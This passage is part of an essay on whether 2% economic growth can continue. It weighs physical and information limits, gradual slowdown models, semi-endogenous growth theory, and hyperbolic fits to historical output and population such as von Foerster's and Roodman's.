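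Murphy argues that economic growth, however we measure it, would have to stop soon after physical growth did. If physical goods make up half of the economy when their supply stops growing, and the whole economy keeps growing tenfold each century, their share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would become almost free, which Murphy considers ludicrous for things nobody can live without. One person could buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that physical goods must keep some minimum share of the economy, say a quarter, and that the economy must therefore level off too.

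The conclusion doesn't follow, because a share of spending is different from a quantity. If physical goods kept a quarter of all spending because their prices rose as people got richer, the quantity of everything else could still grow by 2.7% a year. Real GDP would then grow at 2% (three quarters of 2.7%) with no increase in physical goods. Murphy's point that efficiency has limits is stronger. Electric motors already turn 80% to 90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. These limits rule out large further gains from doing the same things with less energy, but we can't infer from them what new things people might come to value.

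### Could anyone value anything that much?

If growth has to be "really real", someone must eventually enjoy a life of almost unimaginable value. Hanson tried to show how strange this would be by asking what a person would risk to get such a life.

Hanson imagines someone at subsistence level whose satisfaction rises with the square root of their income. They can have today's average income, 20 times subsistence, for certain. Or they can roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive $10^{140}$ times subsistence if every die shows a 1, but stay at subsistence otherwise. If satisfaction at subsistence is 1, the safe offer raises it to $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. The dice give a $10^{-69}$ chance of raising it to $10^{70}$, which makes the expected satisfaction about 11, so the person should roll the dice. Hanson finds it incredible that any experience could be worth such a gamble, and he concludes that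 virtual reality couldn't provide such a standard of living to "creatures like us".

The example depends heavily on the assumption that satisfaction rises with the square root of income. Economists often assume it rises with the logarithm instead, in which case the person would gamble only if the chance of winning were better than about 1 in 108, which isn't absurd. If satisfaction leveled off faster, for instance as 1 − 1/income, they would turn down even an infinite income unless the chance of getting it were at least 95%.

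So an enormous income doesn't have to bring enormous ecstasy, and Hanson's test doesn't show that incomes must stop rising. But his opponents must accept either that future people would take gambles that look insane to us or that most of the growth would do them very little good.

In a second post on Econlib, Caplan imagined a more extreme case, a universe containing one person and a virtual-reality machine in which whatever he thinks happens. He asked why we shouldn't say that this man's standard of living is infinitely greater than ours. Hanson asked in reply whether the man would give up half his ordinary income for an arbitrarily tiny chance of using the machine. If there is some chance so small that he would refuse, he doesn't value the machine infinitely. One of Caplan's readers, Jordan Amdahl, pointed out that even if the machine granted infinitely many wishes, the total satisfaction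 could be finite, provided that each wish mattered sufficiently less than the one before.

Karnofsky tried to make the most generous possible estimate of how much value the galaxy could hold. He supposed, implausibly, that the best second of a person's life was worth as much as everything the world economy produces in a year. He then imagined turning every atom in the galaxy into a person having a "perfect year", in which every second is that good. He put the total at $3 \times 10^{78}$ times today's world output, which 2% annual growth would reach in 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those people to have a year 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

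Karnofsky uses $3 \times 10^8$ seconds per year instead of about $3 \times 10^7$, but correcting this moves the date by little more than a century. One could also object that GDP leaves out most of what makes a moment blissful, so the best second of a life might be worth more than a year of world output. If it were worth ten billion times more, growth could last about 1,200 years longer. To reject the conclusion altogether, you have to believe that some experiences could be dozens of orders of magnitude better than the best human ones. Karnofsky grants that this is possible in theory, and says he never intended a mathematical proof.

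Sandberg and Manheim ran a similar exercise over 100,000 years, about the time it would take to settle the galaxy at close to the speed of light. Growth of 2% a year for that long would multiply the economy by $10^{860}$. They then imagined turning all the matter in the Milky Way into $4 \times 10^{40}$ human beings, and calculated the annual return this would represent on everything humanity could invest today. The return would be 0.08% if each person produced a million dollars of value a year, 0.1% if each produced as much as the whole world does now, and only 0.3% even if each produced $10^{100}$ dollars a year.

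These are averages over a very long time, so they don't rule out 2% growth early on. But under the same assumptions, with $10^{100}$ dollars per person and the whole galaxy available from the start, an economy growing at 2% a year would reach the maximum and have to stop growing in just under 15,000 years. Sandberg and Manheim chose $10^{100}$ dollars because it was implausibly large, yet it allows less than twice as much time as Karnofsky's original calculation.

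### Limits on information

A physical limit on value would settle the question without any guesses about bliss. The most promising candidate is a limit on information. Physicists think a region of space with a given size and energy can hold only a limited number of bits. This limit, called the Bekenstein bound, is about $2.6 \times 10^{43} \times M \times R$ bits for an object of mass $M$ kilograms and radius $R$ meters.

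In a forum discussion of Karnofsky's essay, William Kiely applied the bound to the Earth and got about $10^{75}$ bits. Suppose that today's economy needs only one bit, a deliberately extreme assumption, and that the number of bits must grow in proportion to output. At 2% a year, the economy would fill the Earth's capacity in about 8,700 years. The same method gives roughly 12,400 years for the galaxy.

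The computer scientist Nick Szabo had already argued on his blog, Unenumerated, that atoms are the wrong thing to count. Photons might store at least $10^{30}$ bits each, and converting the Sun's protons and neutrons into photons would provide room for about $10^{97}$ bits. Nobody knows how to do this, and it may be impossible. If it worked, it would give about $10^{40}$ bits for every atom now in the Sun, enough for some 4,700 more years of growth at 2%. Szabo agreed with Hanson that expansion into space is too slow to keep up with exponential growth. He treated whether value per person could keep rising as a separate question.

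The weak point in these calculations is the assumption that value grows in proportion to the number of bits. The philosopher Toby Ord identified the problem in 2009, in the comments under Hanson's post. He made three points:

1. It is only a conjecture, though probably a true one, that a region of space has finitely many distinguishable states.
2. If the conjecture is true, value has some upper bound, but we don't know what it is or how fast it rises as the region gets larger.
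3. Some arrangements of matter might have infinite value.

Sandberg and Manheim answer the third point by arguing that choices reveal what someone values. If the world can be in only finitely many states, anyone who ranks those states has a best one and a worst one, with a finite number of steps between them. This holds even for someone who considers one good infinitely better than another.

Suppose a person prefers any number of blueberries to any number of bananas, and the universe has room for at most $M$ of each. Give each banana a value of 1 and each blueberry a value of $M + 1$. One blueberry then outweighs all the bananas there could ever be, and every number is finite. Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that the argument depends on current physics, but note in its defense that relativity and quantum mechanics both placed tighter limits on what is possible than the theories they replaced.

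Ord's second point, that a finite bound can be far too high to be useful, matters more for growth, and none of this answers it. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the volume humanity could reach in 100,000 years could store at most $10^{134}$ bits. The largest whole number those bits can record in ordinary binary has about $3 \times 10^{133}$ digits. If value could reach that number, 2% growth could last for more than $10^{135}$ years.

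Sandberg and Manheim doubt that any sensible idea of value consists of storing huge numbers, and they are surely right. They conclude that long-run economic growth can be at most polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of time, like the volume of the settlers' sphere. But that conclusion also requires the value of a given amount of matter to stop rising at some point, which is an assumption about value that the speed of light doesn't guarantee.

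### How much of this is physics?

Physics as we now understand it rules out 10,000 more years of today's growth in energy use or computing power, or of 2% annual growth in the amount of matter that people use. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review that otherwise treats very fast growth as possible, says that fundamental limits must eventually stop it, but that they are too distant to matter this century.

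For economic output, the reply must also assume that past some point, people can't keep getting more value from the same matter, energy and computation. Hanson's dice and Karnofsky's perfect year make this assumption attractive, but they do so by appealing to our sense of what a human life could be worth. The 8,200-year date is best understood as the time by which steady growth would require something most people find unbelievable. Someone without firm intuitions about the value of digital minds or invented pleasures can reasonably be less sure.

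I still think the premise is very likely true, partly because of a point Karnofsky makes near the end of his follow-up post. If matter can be arranged to produce astronomically more value than it does today, people would probably get there by discovering the general principles of what they value and how to produce it, and then applying them quickly. Growth would rise sharply and then stop near the limit. For output to rise by 2% a year throughout, the discoveries would have to arrive at just the right pace for more than eighty centuries, and nobody has suggested why they would.

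## Would a slowdown be as extraordinary as an explosion?

Growth of 2% a year will almost certainly end at some point, but it need not end abruptly. Karnofsky argues that growth must speed up, stop or give way to something else weird. Vinding objects that it could also slow gradually, as world growth has since the 1960s, while output keeps rising. He doesn't find that prospect particularly weird or wild.

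So a skeptic can agree that steady growth must end and add that it will probably end in the least strange way available.

### World growth since 1965

In a 2017 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Vinding divides economic history into doublings of world output instead of years. He uses the economic historian James DeLong's estimates, starting in the year 920. Output doubled about eight times between then and 1965, and growth sped up with each doubling, from 0.13% a year to 5.9%. Output then doubled three more times by 2012, and growth slowed each time, to 4.4%, 4.0% and 3.5%. Some sources put the last figure nearer 2.5%. Vinding thinks growth had never slowed like this before.

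The slowdown covers only a short stretch of years at the end of a long record, but more than a quarter of the economy's doublings in that record. People who expect growth to speed up as the economy gets bigger can hardly object to counting in doublings, since their theory makes growth depend on the economy's size.

Part of the fall in world economic growth since the 1960s comes from slower population growth, though, as Vinding accepts. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that output per person at the technological frontier has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Davidson sees no sign of this growth speeding up and some recent sign of it slowing, but it has fallen far less than the world figure.

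To extend the curve, Vinding assumes that growth after the 1965 peak mirrors growth before it, doubling by doubling. This gives the following path, with the yearly increase in trillions of 1990 dollars:

| Year | World output (2012 = 1) | Growth rate | Yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (estimate) | 1 | 3.5% | 2.1 |
| 2037 | 2 | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| 2082 | 4 | 1% | 2.9 |
| 2162 | 8 | 0.5% | 2.9 |
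| 2372 | 16 | 0.25% | 2.9 |
| 2992 | 32 | 0.13% | 3.0 |

From 2082 on, the world adds almost the same amount of output every year, so growth has become linear.

This is more curve-drawing than theory, and its first test went only moderately well. The mirror image of 2012 is 1900, when the world economy grew by 2.5%, a percentage point less than the 3.5% in the table. Vinding suggests that poorer countries catching up might explain the difference, because advanced economies were growing by only 1.2% to 2.0% around 2012. He calls the result neither a clear match nor a clear falsification. He concludes only that it would be overconfident to be more than about 90% sure that growth rates will be higher in the future, which leaves plenty of room for an explosion.

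Vinding makes a better argument from the reply's own premise. If the potential for growth is finite, the growth rate must peak at some point, but that peak may already have passed.

### How mild a slowdown can be

Suppose someone earns $50,000 a year and gets a raise of $1,000, which is 2%. Under linear growth, they and their successors get another $1,000 every year. After 50 years the income has doubled and the raise is 1%. After 150 years the income has quadrupled and the raise is 0.5%. The growth rate falls from 2% to 1.96% in the first year, and by less each year after that. World growth has generally ranged from slightly below zero to about 7% a year, according to Karnofsky, so it would take decades to be sure that a slowdown like this was happening.

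Linear growth never stops. A logistic curve, which biologists often use for populations, levels off at a ceiling $K$:

$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{Y}{K}\right)$$

When output $Y$ is tiny compared with the ceiling, it grows at almost the full rate $r$. If $r$ is 2% a year, growth is 1.8% when output reaches a tenth of the ceiling, 1% at the halfway point and 0.2% at nine tenths. Getting from one tenth to nine tenths takes $\ln 81 / r$, or about 220 years, so a person could live through a third of the transition and mostly notice that they were getting richer.

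That last formula doesn't include the ceiling, so the fade takes 220 years whether the economy can grow another tenfold or by a factor of $10^{70}$. In the second case, growth would stay close to 2% for about 8,000 years before the fade began. A distant physical limit therefore gives no reason to expect slower growth soon, and Vinding needs some other cause that would slow the economy long before it reached that limit.

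The next table compares where several paths lead after 75 years. The explosion in the last row is deliberately late and short.

| Path | Growth rate after 75 years | Output after 75 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stops today | 0% | 1 |
| Linear, starting at 2% | 0.8% | 2.5 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling ten times today's output | 1.3% | 3.3 |
| Steady 2% | 2% | 4.4 |
| 2% for 55 years, then 30% for 20 years | 30% | About 565 |

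Someone who expected steady growth would be wrong by a factor of less than two if growth turned out to be linear, and by a factor of more than a hundred if the explosion happened. Even if growth stopped today, the result would be much closer to steady growth than the explosion would be.

Linear growth would also take much longer to reach physical limits. In Murphy's calculation, energy use rises ten-thousandfold in 400 years, enough to need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it instead rose by a fixed amount each year, equal to 2% of today's use, the same increase would take 500,000 years. So a constant yearly gain could continue for far longer than ten thousand years, even though a constant percentage rate can't last that long.

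Karnofsky could answer that a fixed yearly gain in income isn't a steady pace of improvement, because an extra $1,000 means much less to someone with an income of $500,000 than to someone with $50,000. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, the yearly gain in satisfaction shrinks along with the percentage growth in income. But it would be odd to call a world stagnant if people's incomes still rose by as much each year as they do now.

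### Why growth theory expects a slowdown

Economists have reasons to expect slower growth that have nothing to do with atoms or sunlight. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means percentage growth per researcher. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing American spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. The fall in productivity makes the slowdown sound larger than it was, because productivity defined this way falls even when growth stays constant, as long as effort rises. Growth itself fell to a little over half its earlier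 rate, despite 23 times the effort.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in particular technologies. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity showed similar declines for crop yields and for treatments for cancer and heart disease.

One possible cause is that some improvements, such as the large gains in the efficiency of electric motors, can happen only once. New technologies can replace old ones, so Bloom and colleagues also checked the economy as a whole. Research productivity had fallen there too, which means new products had not fully made up for exhausted ones.

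Economists capture this with semi-endogenous growth models. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses the same equation for productivity that Abbot and Malani used for energy limits, with $N$ for the number of people who produce ideas:

$$g_A = \alpha N^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

As productivity $A$ rises, the term $A^{-\beta}$ drags growth down. Growth can stay constant only if $N^{\lambda}$ rises just fast enough to offset the drag. Working this out gives a simple rule for the long run:

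$$g_y = \gamma n, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lambda\sigma}{\beta}$$

Here $g_y$ is growth in income per person, $n$ is growth in the number of people producing ideas, and $\sigma$ measures how strongly ideas raise income. The models are called semi-endogenous because people in the model create the ideas, but the long-run growth rate still depends on population growth.

Jones gets a $\gamma$ of about one third from estimates in the research on idea production. American research effort grew by 4.3% a year, which on this rule could sustain income growth of about 1.4% a year. But effort grew that fast partly because a rising share of people and money went into research, and a share can't rise forever. If the population and the number of researchers both grew at 1% a year, income growth would eventually fall to about a third of a percent.

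Even 1% is more than demographers expect. The United Nations (2024) projected that world population would rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, which averages less than 0.4% a year, and then begin to fall. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier.

What happens next depends on whether the population levels off or shrinks. If the number of researchers stays constant, living standards rise without limit, but their growth rate keeps falling. Starting from growth rate $g_0$, the rate after $t$ years is $g_0/(1+\beta g_0 t)$, taking $\sigma$ as 1. With $\beta = 1$, living standards grow linearly, so 2% growth becomes 1% after 50 years. With $\beta = 3$, one of the estimates that Jones uses, growth would fall to 1% in about 17 years and to 0.5% in 50. The number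 of researchers won't stop growing overnight, since countries like India can still train many more, so growth should slow more gradually than this.

If the population shrinks, growth in living standards falls toward zero. Jones considers a population that falls by 1% a year while productivity initially grows by 1% a year. Income per person then levels off at 60% to 90% above its starting point. By his formula, growth drops to 0.3–0.4% after 50 years and 0.1–0.2% after 100.

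These models also cast doubt on the idea that steady growth is the default. With a constant number of researchers, growth is exponential only if $\beta$ is exactly zero. Growth fades if $\beta is slightly above zero and accelerates without limit if it is slightly below. Davidson found similar knife-edge conditions in many growth models. Semi-endogenous models avoid this one by letting the number of researchers grow exponentially, but the population projections suggest that growth in researchers won't stay exponential through the century.

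Davidson is about 75% confident that these models explain the recent period of steady growth, and he considers stagnation highly plausible. He considers explosive growth plausible too, because the equation doesn't require the researchers to be human. If AI systems could do the research and rising output funded more of them, $N$ could grow much faster than any human population. So the theory predicts that growth will slow if research continues to depend on people.

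### Has productivity been growing in a straight line?

The slowdown may already have started, long before population growth ends. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) examines total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't explain by the amount of labor and capital. Philippon finds that it rises by increments that stay about the same size for long periods, rather than exponentially, as growth theory has long assumed.

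In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested this more formally. If American productivity is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That increase amounted to 2.5% growth at first, but only 1% after 60 years, when productivity had reached 2.5. An exponential model fitted to the years up to 1983 predicts far too much productivity for the decades after, while a linear model comes close.

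They then compared the two models' forecasts of productivity ten years ahead, starting with a 90% prior on the exponential model. The evidence was inconclusive up to 1960. By 2022, when the data end, nearly all the weight had moved to the linear model, which cut the mean squared error of the American forecasts by more than half compared with the exponential model. The linear model also did better in most of the 23 countries they examined.

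Output per person grows somewhat faster than linearly, because firms invest in more capital as productivity rises. Its yearly gains get larger, but its percentage growth rate still falls toward zero. On this account, no special event caused the slowdown of recent decades, and it surprised economists because they had fitted the wrong curve.

However, the straight line has bends where the size of the increments changed, which Philippon dates to the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Neither model in the 2026 paper could have predicted the last of these, when American increments roughly tripled. A straight line fitted between two bends can't be used to predict when the next one will come. Still, the bend of the 1930s was far from an explosion. It raised the estimated percentage growth of American productivity only from about 1.5% to about 2%.

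Linear growth could also prove optimistic. American productivity rose by constant amounts while research effort multiplied, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explain why so much more research was needed. If ideas are getting harder to find, these gains should shrink once the number of researchers stops rising.

Economists disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find that American firms' patents per unit of research input have been rising. Firms that patent more still grow more, and that relationship has been fairly steady, but the growth that patents don't account for has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can file more of them without inventing more. But if Fort and colleagues are right, something other than a shortage of ideas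 is holding growth back, and the semi-endogenous forecast loses some of its support. Growth would still have slowed, though the cause would be less certain and the slowdown perhaps more likely to reverse.

### The end of growth would still be momentous

Karnofsky counts gradual slowing as a form of stagnation and thinks it would have large consequences. People are used to an economy in which one group can gain without another losing. Once growth ended, they would mostly argue over how to divide what there is, and this would be permanent. He also points out that if today's growth rate can't last more than about another 82 centuries, ours is very likely among the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be.

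Vinding largely agrees with him on this. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Vinding calls the present "an extremely special time" because, if civilization survives, these few centuries would be its period of fastest growth in a history that might last a trillion years. Small changes made now might also have unusually lasting effects, though he isn't sure of that.

A slow decline can also lead somewhere very strange, even if no single year along the way would look extraordinary. In Jones's shrinking world the population halves about every 70 years, so ten billion people become fewer than ten million in roughly seven centuries. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet. In his model, a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate can get stuck in this decline, because by then each additional person adds so little to the existing stock of ideas that having more children no longer seems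 worth it.

If "extraordinary" means momentous, a slowdown and an explosion can be comparable. Either could end the kind of economy people know, and it isn't obvious that an explosion followed by abundance would matter more than a permanent end to growth. If it means unlike anything seen before, an explosion would be more extraordinary. The world economy has never grown by 30% a year, whereas growth of 0.5% a year would return it to the rate of about 1750, although at a level of wealth and technology never before seen with such slow growth.

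The skeptics' objection is about probability, and the evidence from ordinary economic growth makes a slowdown look far more likely than an explosion. Davidson describes a survey in which experts expected world output per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A fall to 1% is only about one standard deviation below that forecast, so the experts saw slower growth as an ordinary possibility. Every expert gave at least a 90% chance that average growth would stay below 5%. However, they weren't specialists in forecasts this long, and nobody showed them the longer historical record or asked about unlikely outcomes, so we can't tell from the survey whether they would have given explosive growth a 5% chance or a one-in-a-million chance.

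A slowdown also requires less change than an explosion. Birth rates are already falling and new ideas already take more research to find, so growth will fade if these trends continue and nothing makes up for them. An explosion requires something new, such as machines that can replace human researchers. Someone with strong evidence that such machines are coming may still think an explosion more likely, but the fact that steady growth can't continue forever isn't evidence that they are.

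Skeptics who give this answer, however, can no longer say that growth will stay at a few percent a year because it always has, since they now expect it to fall. Their case rests on about half a century of slowing world growth and on a theory about where ideas come from. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but calls the recent slowdown a historical aberration. It argues that for most of history, people got better at finding ideas faster than the ideas got harder to find. If that longer pattern is the better guide, the decline since the 1960s could be temporary.

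## Which stretch of history should set the expectation?

Physical limits may mean growth of a few percent a year must end, but they don't mean it will speed up first. Defenders of the reply need a second argument to argue that an explosion is likely, and they usually take it from history. The world economy has grown faster and faster over thousands of years, so someone who expects the future to resemble the past might expect growth to speed up again.

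Skeptics also appeal to history, but to a shorter stretch of it. The disagreement is about the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is. This century follows about fifty years of slowing world growth, 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries and 10,000 years of acceleration, and each of these trends suggests a different future.

### Two records of growth

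Output per person at the technological frontier has grown by about 2% a year since the late 19th century. On a logarithmic chart, US output per person is almost a straight line, and the only large dip is the Great Depression.

World output as a whole has a very different history. Davidson gives rough dates for three milestones:

| Growth rate of world output | First exceeded | Doubling time at that rate |
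|---|---|---|
| 0.03% a year | 5000 BC | 2,300 years |
| 0.3% a year | 1400 | 230 years |
| 3% a year | Shortly after 1900 | 23 years |

The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second took about 500. Anyone who extrapolates this pattern will expect a third tenfold rise, to 30%, within decades.

The two records also measure different things. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so growth in world output was mostly growth in population. But population growth doesn't explain all of the acceleration. Davidson looked at output in the United States, England and France, including output per person, and saw that growth sped up in data starting in 1700 or 1800 but looked exponential in data starting around 1900.

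### How a hyperbola sets a date

The simplest way to extend the long record is to assume that the growth rate $g$ depends on the size of the economy $Y$:

$$g = aY^b$$

Here $a$ is a constant, and $b$ measures how strongly size affects growth. If $b$ is 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time output quadruples.

Since output grows at rate $g$, the growth rate itself grows at rate $bg$, which gives $dg/dt = bg^2$. This is easier to follow with $1/g$, which falls by exactly $b$ every year. Growth becomes infinite when $1/g$ reaches zero, so the time left is

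$$T = \frac{1}{bg}$$

If growth starts at 3% and $b = 0.5$, $1/g$ starts at 33.3 and reaches zero after about 67 years. Most of the acceleration comes at the end. Growth is only 7.5% after 40 years, but 30% after 60 and 300% after 66.

The same formula also gives past growth rates. If growth is 3% in 2026 and infinite in 2093, it should have been 0.3% in about 1425 and 0.03% in about 4575 BC. Those dates are very close to Davidson's first two milestones. But the curve reaches 3% only now, whereas the real economy reached it more than a century ago and then stopped accelerating for a long time. If the economy had followed the formula from 3% in 1900, growth would have become infinite around 1967.

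AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes the same mismatch, using estimates of world output by the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong, whose figures Vinding also used. The estimates suggest that $b$ is between 0.5 and 0.75. Applied to growth between 1300 and 1950, the model predicts infinite output in the late 20th century. Actual growth fell well behind that trend, and it has slowed over the last half-century.

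### Roodman's fit

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. David Roodman, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to a hyperbolic model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

When David Roodman ran his model 10,000 times from 10,000 BC, output reached infinity in 1527 in the median run. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years. Under the model, the chance of output never reaching infinity was 1 in $10^{69}$.

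That figure assumes that the model is right, and Roodman's own test suggests that it leaves something out. For each date in the record, he fitted the model to the earlier data only and compared actual output with the model's simulations. If the model were correct, actual output should have been scattered evenly across the simulated range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in roughly 90% or more of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were on the low side. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was therefore faster than the earlier trend would suggest, and recent growth has been slower.

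Davidson reports that the recent figures fall between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's predictions, so they are not wildly improbable. But the model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, about twice the actual rate in recent decades. That forecast follows from the model's date for infinite output, because a hyperbola with $b = 0.5$ must be growing by about 7% a year when it is 27 years from infinity.

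Davidson built a variant that ties the forecast more closely to recent growth. It moves the median date for 30% growth from 2043 to 2082, but its 80% range, from 2035 to 2870, leaves the date very uncertain. Roodman's original model depends on old data. It makes explosive growth by 2100 more likely than not if the data start in 1300 or earlier, but Davidson found that it no longer does when all data before 1600 are removed.

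Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, concludes that the world economy tends toward instability over the long term. He doesn't expect infinite output, but he thinks the economy could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash. His conclusion supports the modest version of the reply, that steady growth is not a safe default, but it supports predicting a collapse about as much as an explosion.

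### Infinite population by 13 November 2026

A hyperbola fitted to 2,000 years of history has already failed once, in the population model that Thorstad cites. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the model in 1960 and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper's real margin of error was five and a half years either way.

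Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as it gets larger. People can communicate and cooperate, so von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger human population might cope better with nature and therefore grow faster. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, and Napoleon to within 30.

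Their formula was roughly

$$N = \frac{180 \text{ billion}}{\text{years left until late 2026}}$$

The formula worked well for decades. In 1987, Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula only began to falter around 1993. By 2020 it predicted a population of more than 25 billion, but the actual population was below 8 billion. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) put the figure for July 2026 at 8.2 billion.

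The population growth rate peaked in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, and had fallen by more than half by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026) in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. Yet the formula kept giving good totals for about thirty years after growth stopped accelerating. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a hyperbola to population from the year 1 to 1973 and accounts for 99.9% of the variation, even though growth was slowing for the last ten years of that period. A close fit to totals is therefore weak evidence that growth is still accelerating.

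Von Foerster's equation failed because families chose to have fewer children, which Cohen says it didn't allow for. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, defends the paper as tongue-in-cheek and argues that von Foerster expected some form of social, biological or ecological control to take effect. Physical limits didn't cause the failure, because growth stopped accelerating while the population was still a tiny fraction of what physics would allow.

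Growth in world output has slowed less than population growth. Roodman also points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Growth was slow from 200 BC to AD 1000, for example, and the world economy didn't grow at all between 1200 and 1400, yet the acceleration resumed both times.

Davidson compared these pauses with the present one. The economy grew only 1.7-fold during the first and not at all during the second, but it has grown 5.4-fold since 1970 without growth speeding up. At the frontier, the pause has lasted about 120 years, during which output grew 10- to 15-fold. If the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, as it does in hyperbolic growth, a pause that lasts through so much expansion is hard to attribute to chance. Vinding's count of slowing doublings supports the same conclusion.

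### A smooth curve or a few steps?

The long record may not show a smooth acceleration. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted population growth with data back to 10,000 BC and found that von Foerster's hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve that would have given a population of only 0.8 billion today and reached infinity in the year 3130. Growth then became about four times as fast, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

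Yakovenko's own forecast shows how hard it is to extend such curves. It puts the population peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, a figure the world has nearly reached. The Census Bureau expects the population to reach 9 billion by 2039 and peak at 10.6 billion in 2092.

In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson divided history into growth modes, long periods of roughly exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. Foraging came first, then farming, then industry. Hanson calculated that if another transition comes and resembles the earlier ones, the world economy could move within a century to a mode in which it doubles every two weeks or faster. Doubling every two weeks would increase output about 67-million-fold in a year. Even a slower new mode, in which output doubled every two years, would produce twenty doublings in forty years.

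This forecast rests on very few transitions. Karnofsky, who quotes it on Cold Takes, considers it a reasonable best guess but sees no very strong reason to think growth modes follow a pattern in their timing or speed.

Ben Garfinkel is more skeptical about the long record. According to Davidson, Garfinkel thinks growth may have risen in one slow step between about 1500 and 1900, with perhaps another around the beginning of farming. On this view, the long acceleration before 1500 may not have happened, and the data that seem to show it are too uncertain to establish whether it did.

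The estimates for early history are certainly rough. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BC with a world output of $1.6 billion, which is an estimated four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Davidson accepts that growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1600. In that case, the milestone of 0.3% growth in 1400 means little, and the tenfold rises no longer appear to arrive at ever shorter intervals.

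Roodman tested whether errors in the data would change his forecast by pushing every figure to the top or bottom of its range of uncertainty, and the median date moved by less than five years. This doesn't answer Garfinkel, because a hyperbolic model would predict an explosion even if the growth rate had risen in a single step. Nobody doubts that growth was much slower in ancient times than it is now, and a hyperbolic model can only account for the difference if growth accelerates as the economy gets larger.

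A comparison of isolated regions gives some evidence for a smoother process. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have developed better technology. By 1500, the ranking by technology matched the ranking by initial population exactly. Chance alone would produce a perfect match once in 120 times. But Eurasia may have had other advantages, such as more plants and animals that people could domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

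Karnofsky thinks the record is a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, but says he is far from confident of it. If better data showed distinct growth modes instead, he would keep his conclusions but consider the arguments for them somewhat weaker. He argues that either history would be enough to make a future explosion plausible.

The hyperbolic history is more useful to Davidson than the stepwise one. If growth follows a hyperbola, the next jump is due soon because the intervals keep shrinking. If it moves in steps, history shows that large jumps can happen but gives very little indication of when. Davidson argues that people who believe in steps would have to explain why growth jumped in the past but can't do so again. But a skeptic about this century needs only the weaker claim that jumps are possible but rare.

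### Three stories, and the objection that 30% has never happened

Davidson sorts readings of the growth record into three "stories". The *standard story* extends the steady growth of the last 150 years, though he also uses the name for a large slowdown or a rise to 4% a year. The *explosive growth story* extends the acceleration of the last 10,000 years, which would bring growth to 30% by 2100. In the *ignorance story*, growth has risen enormously for reasons nobody fully understands, so we shouldn't rule out another rise.

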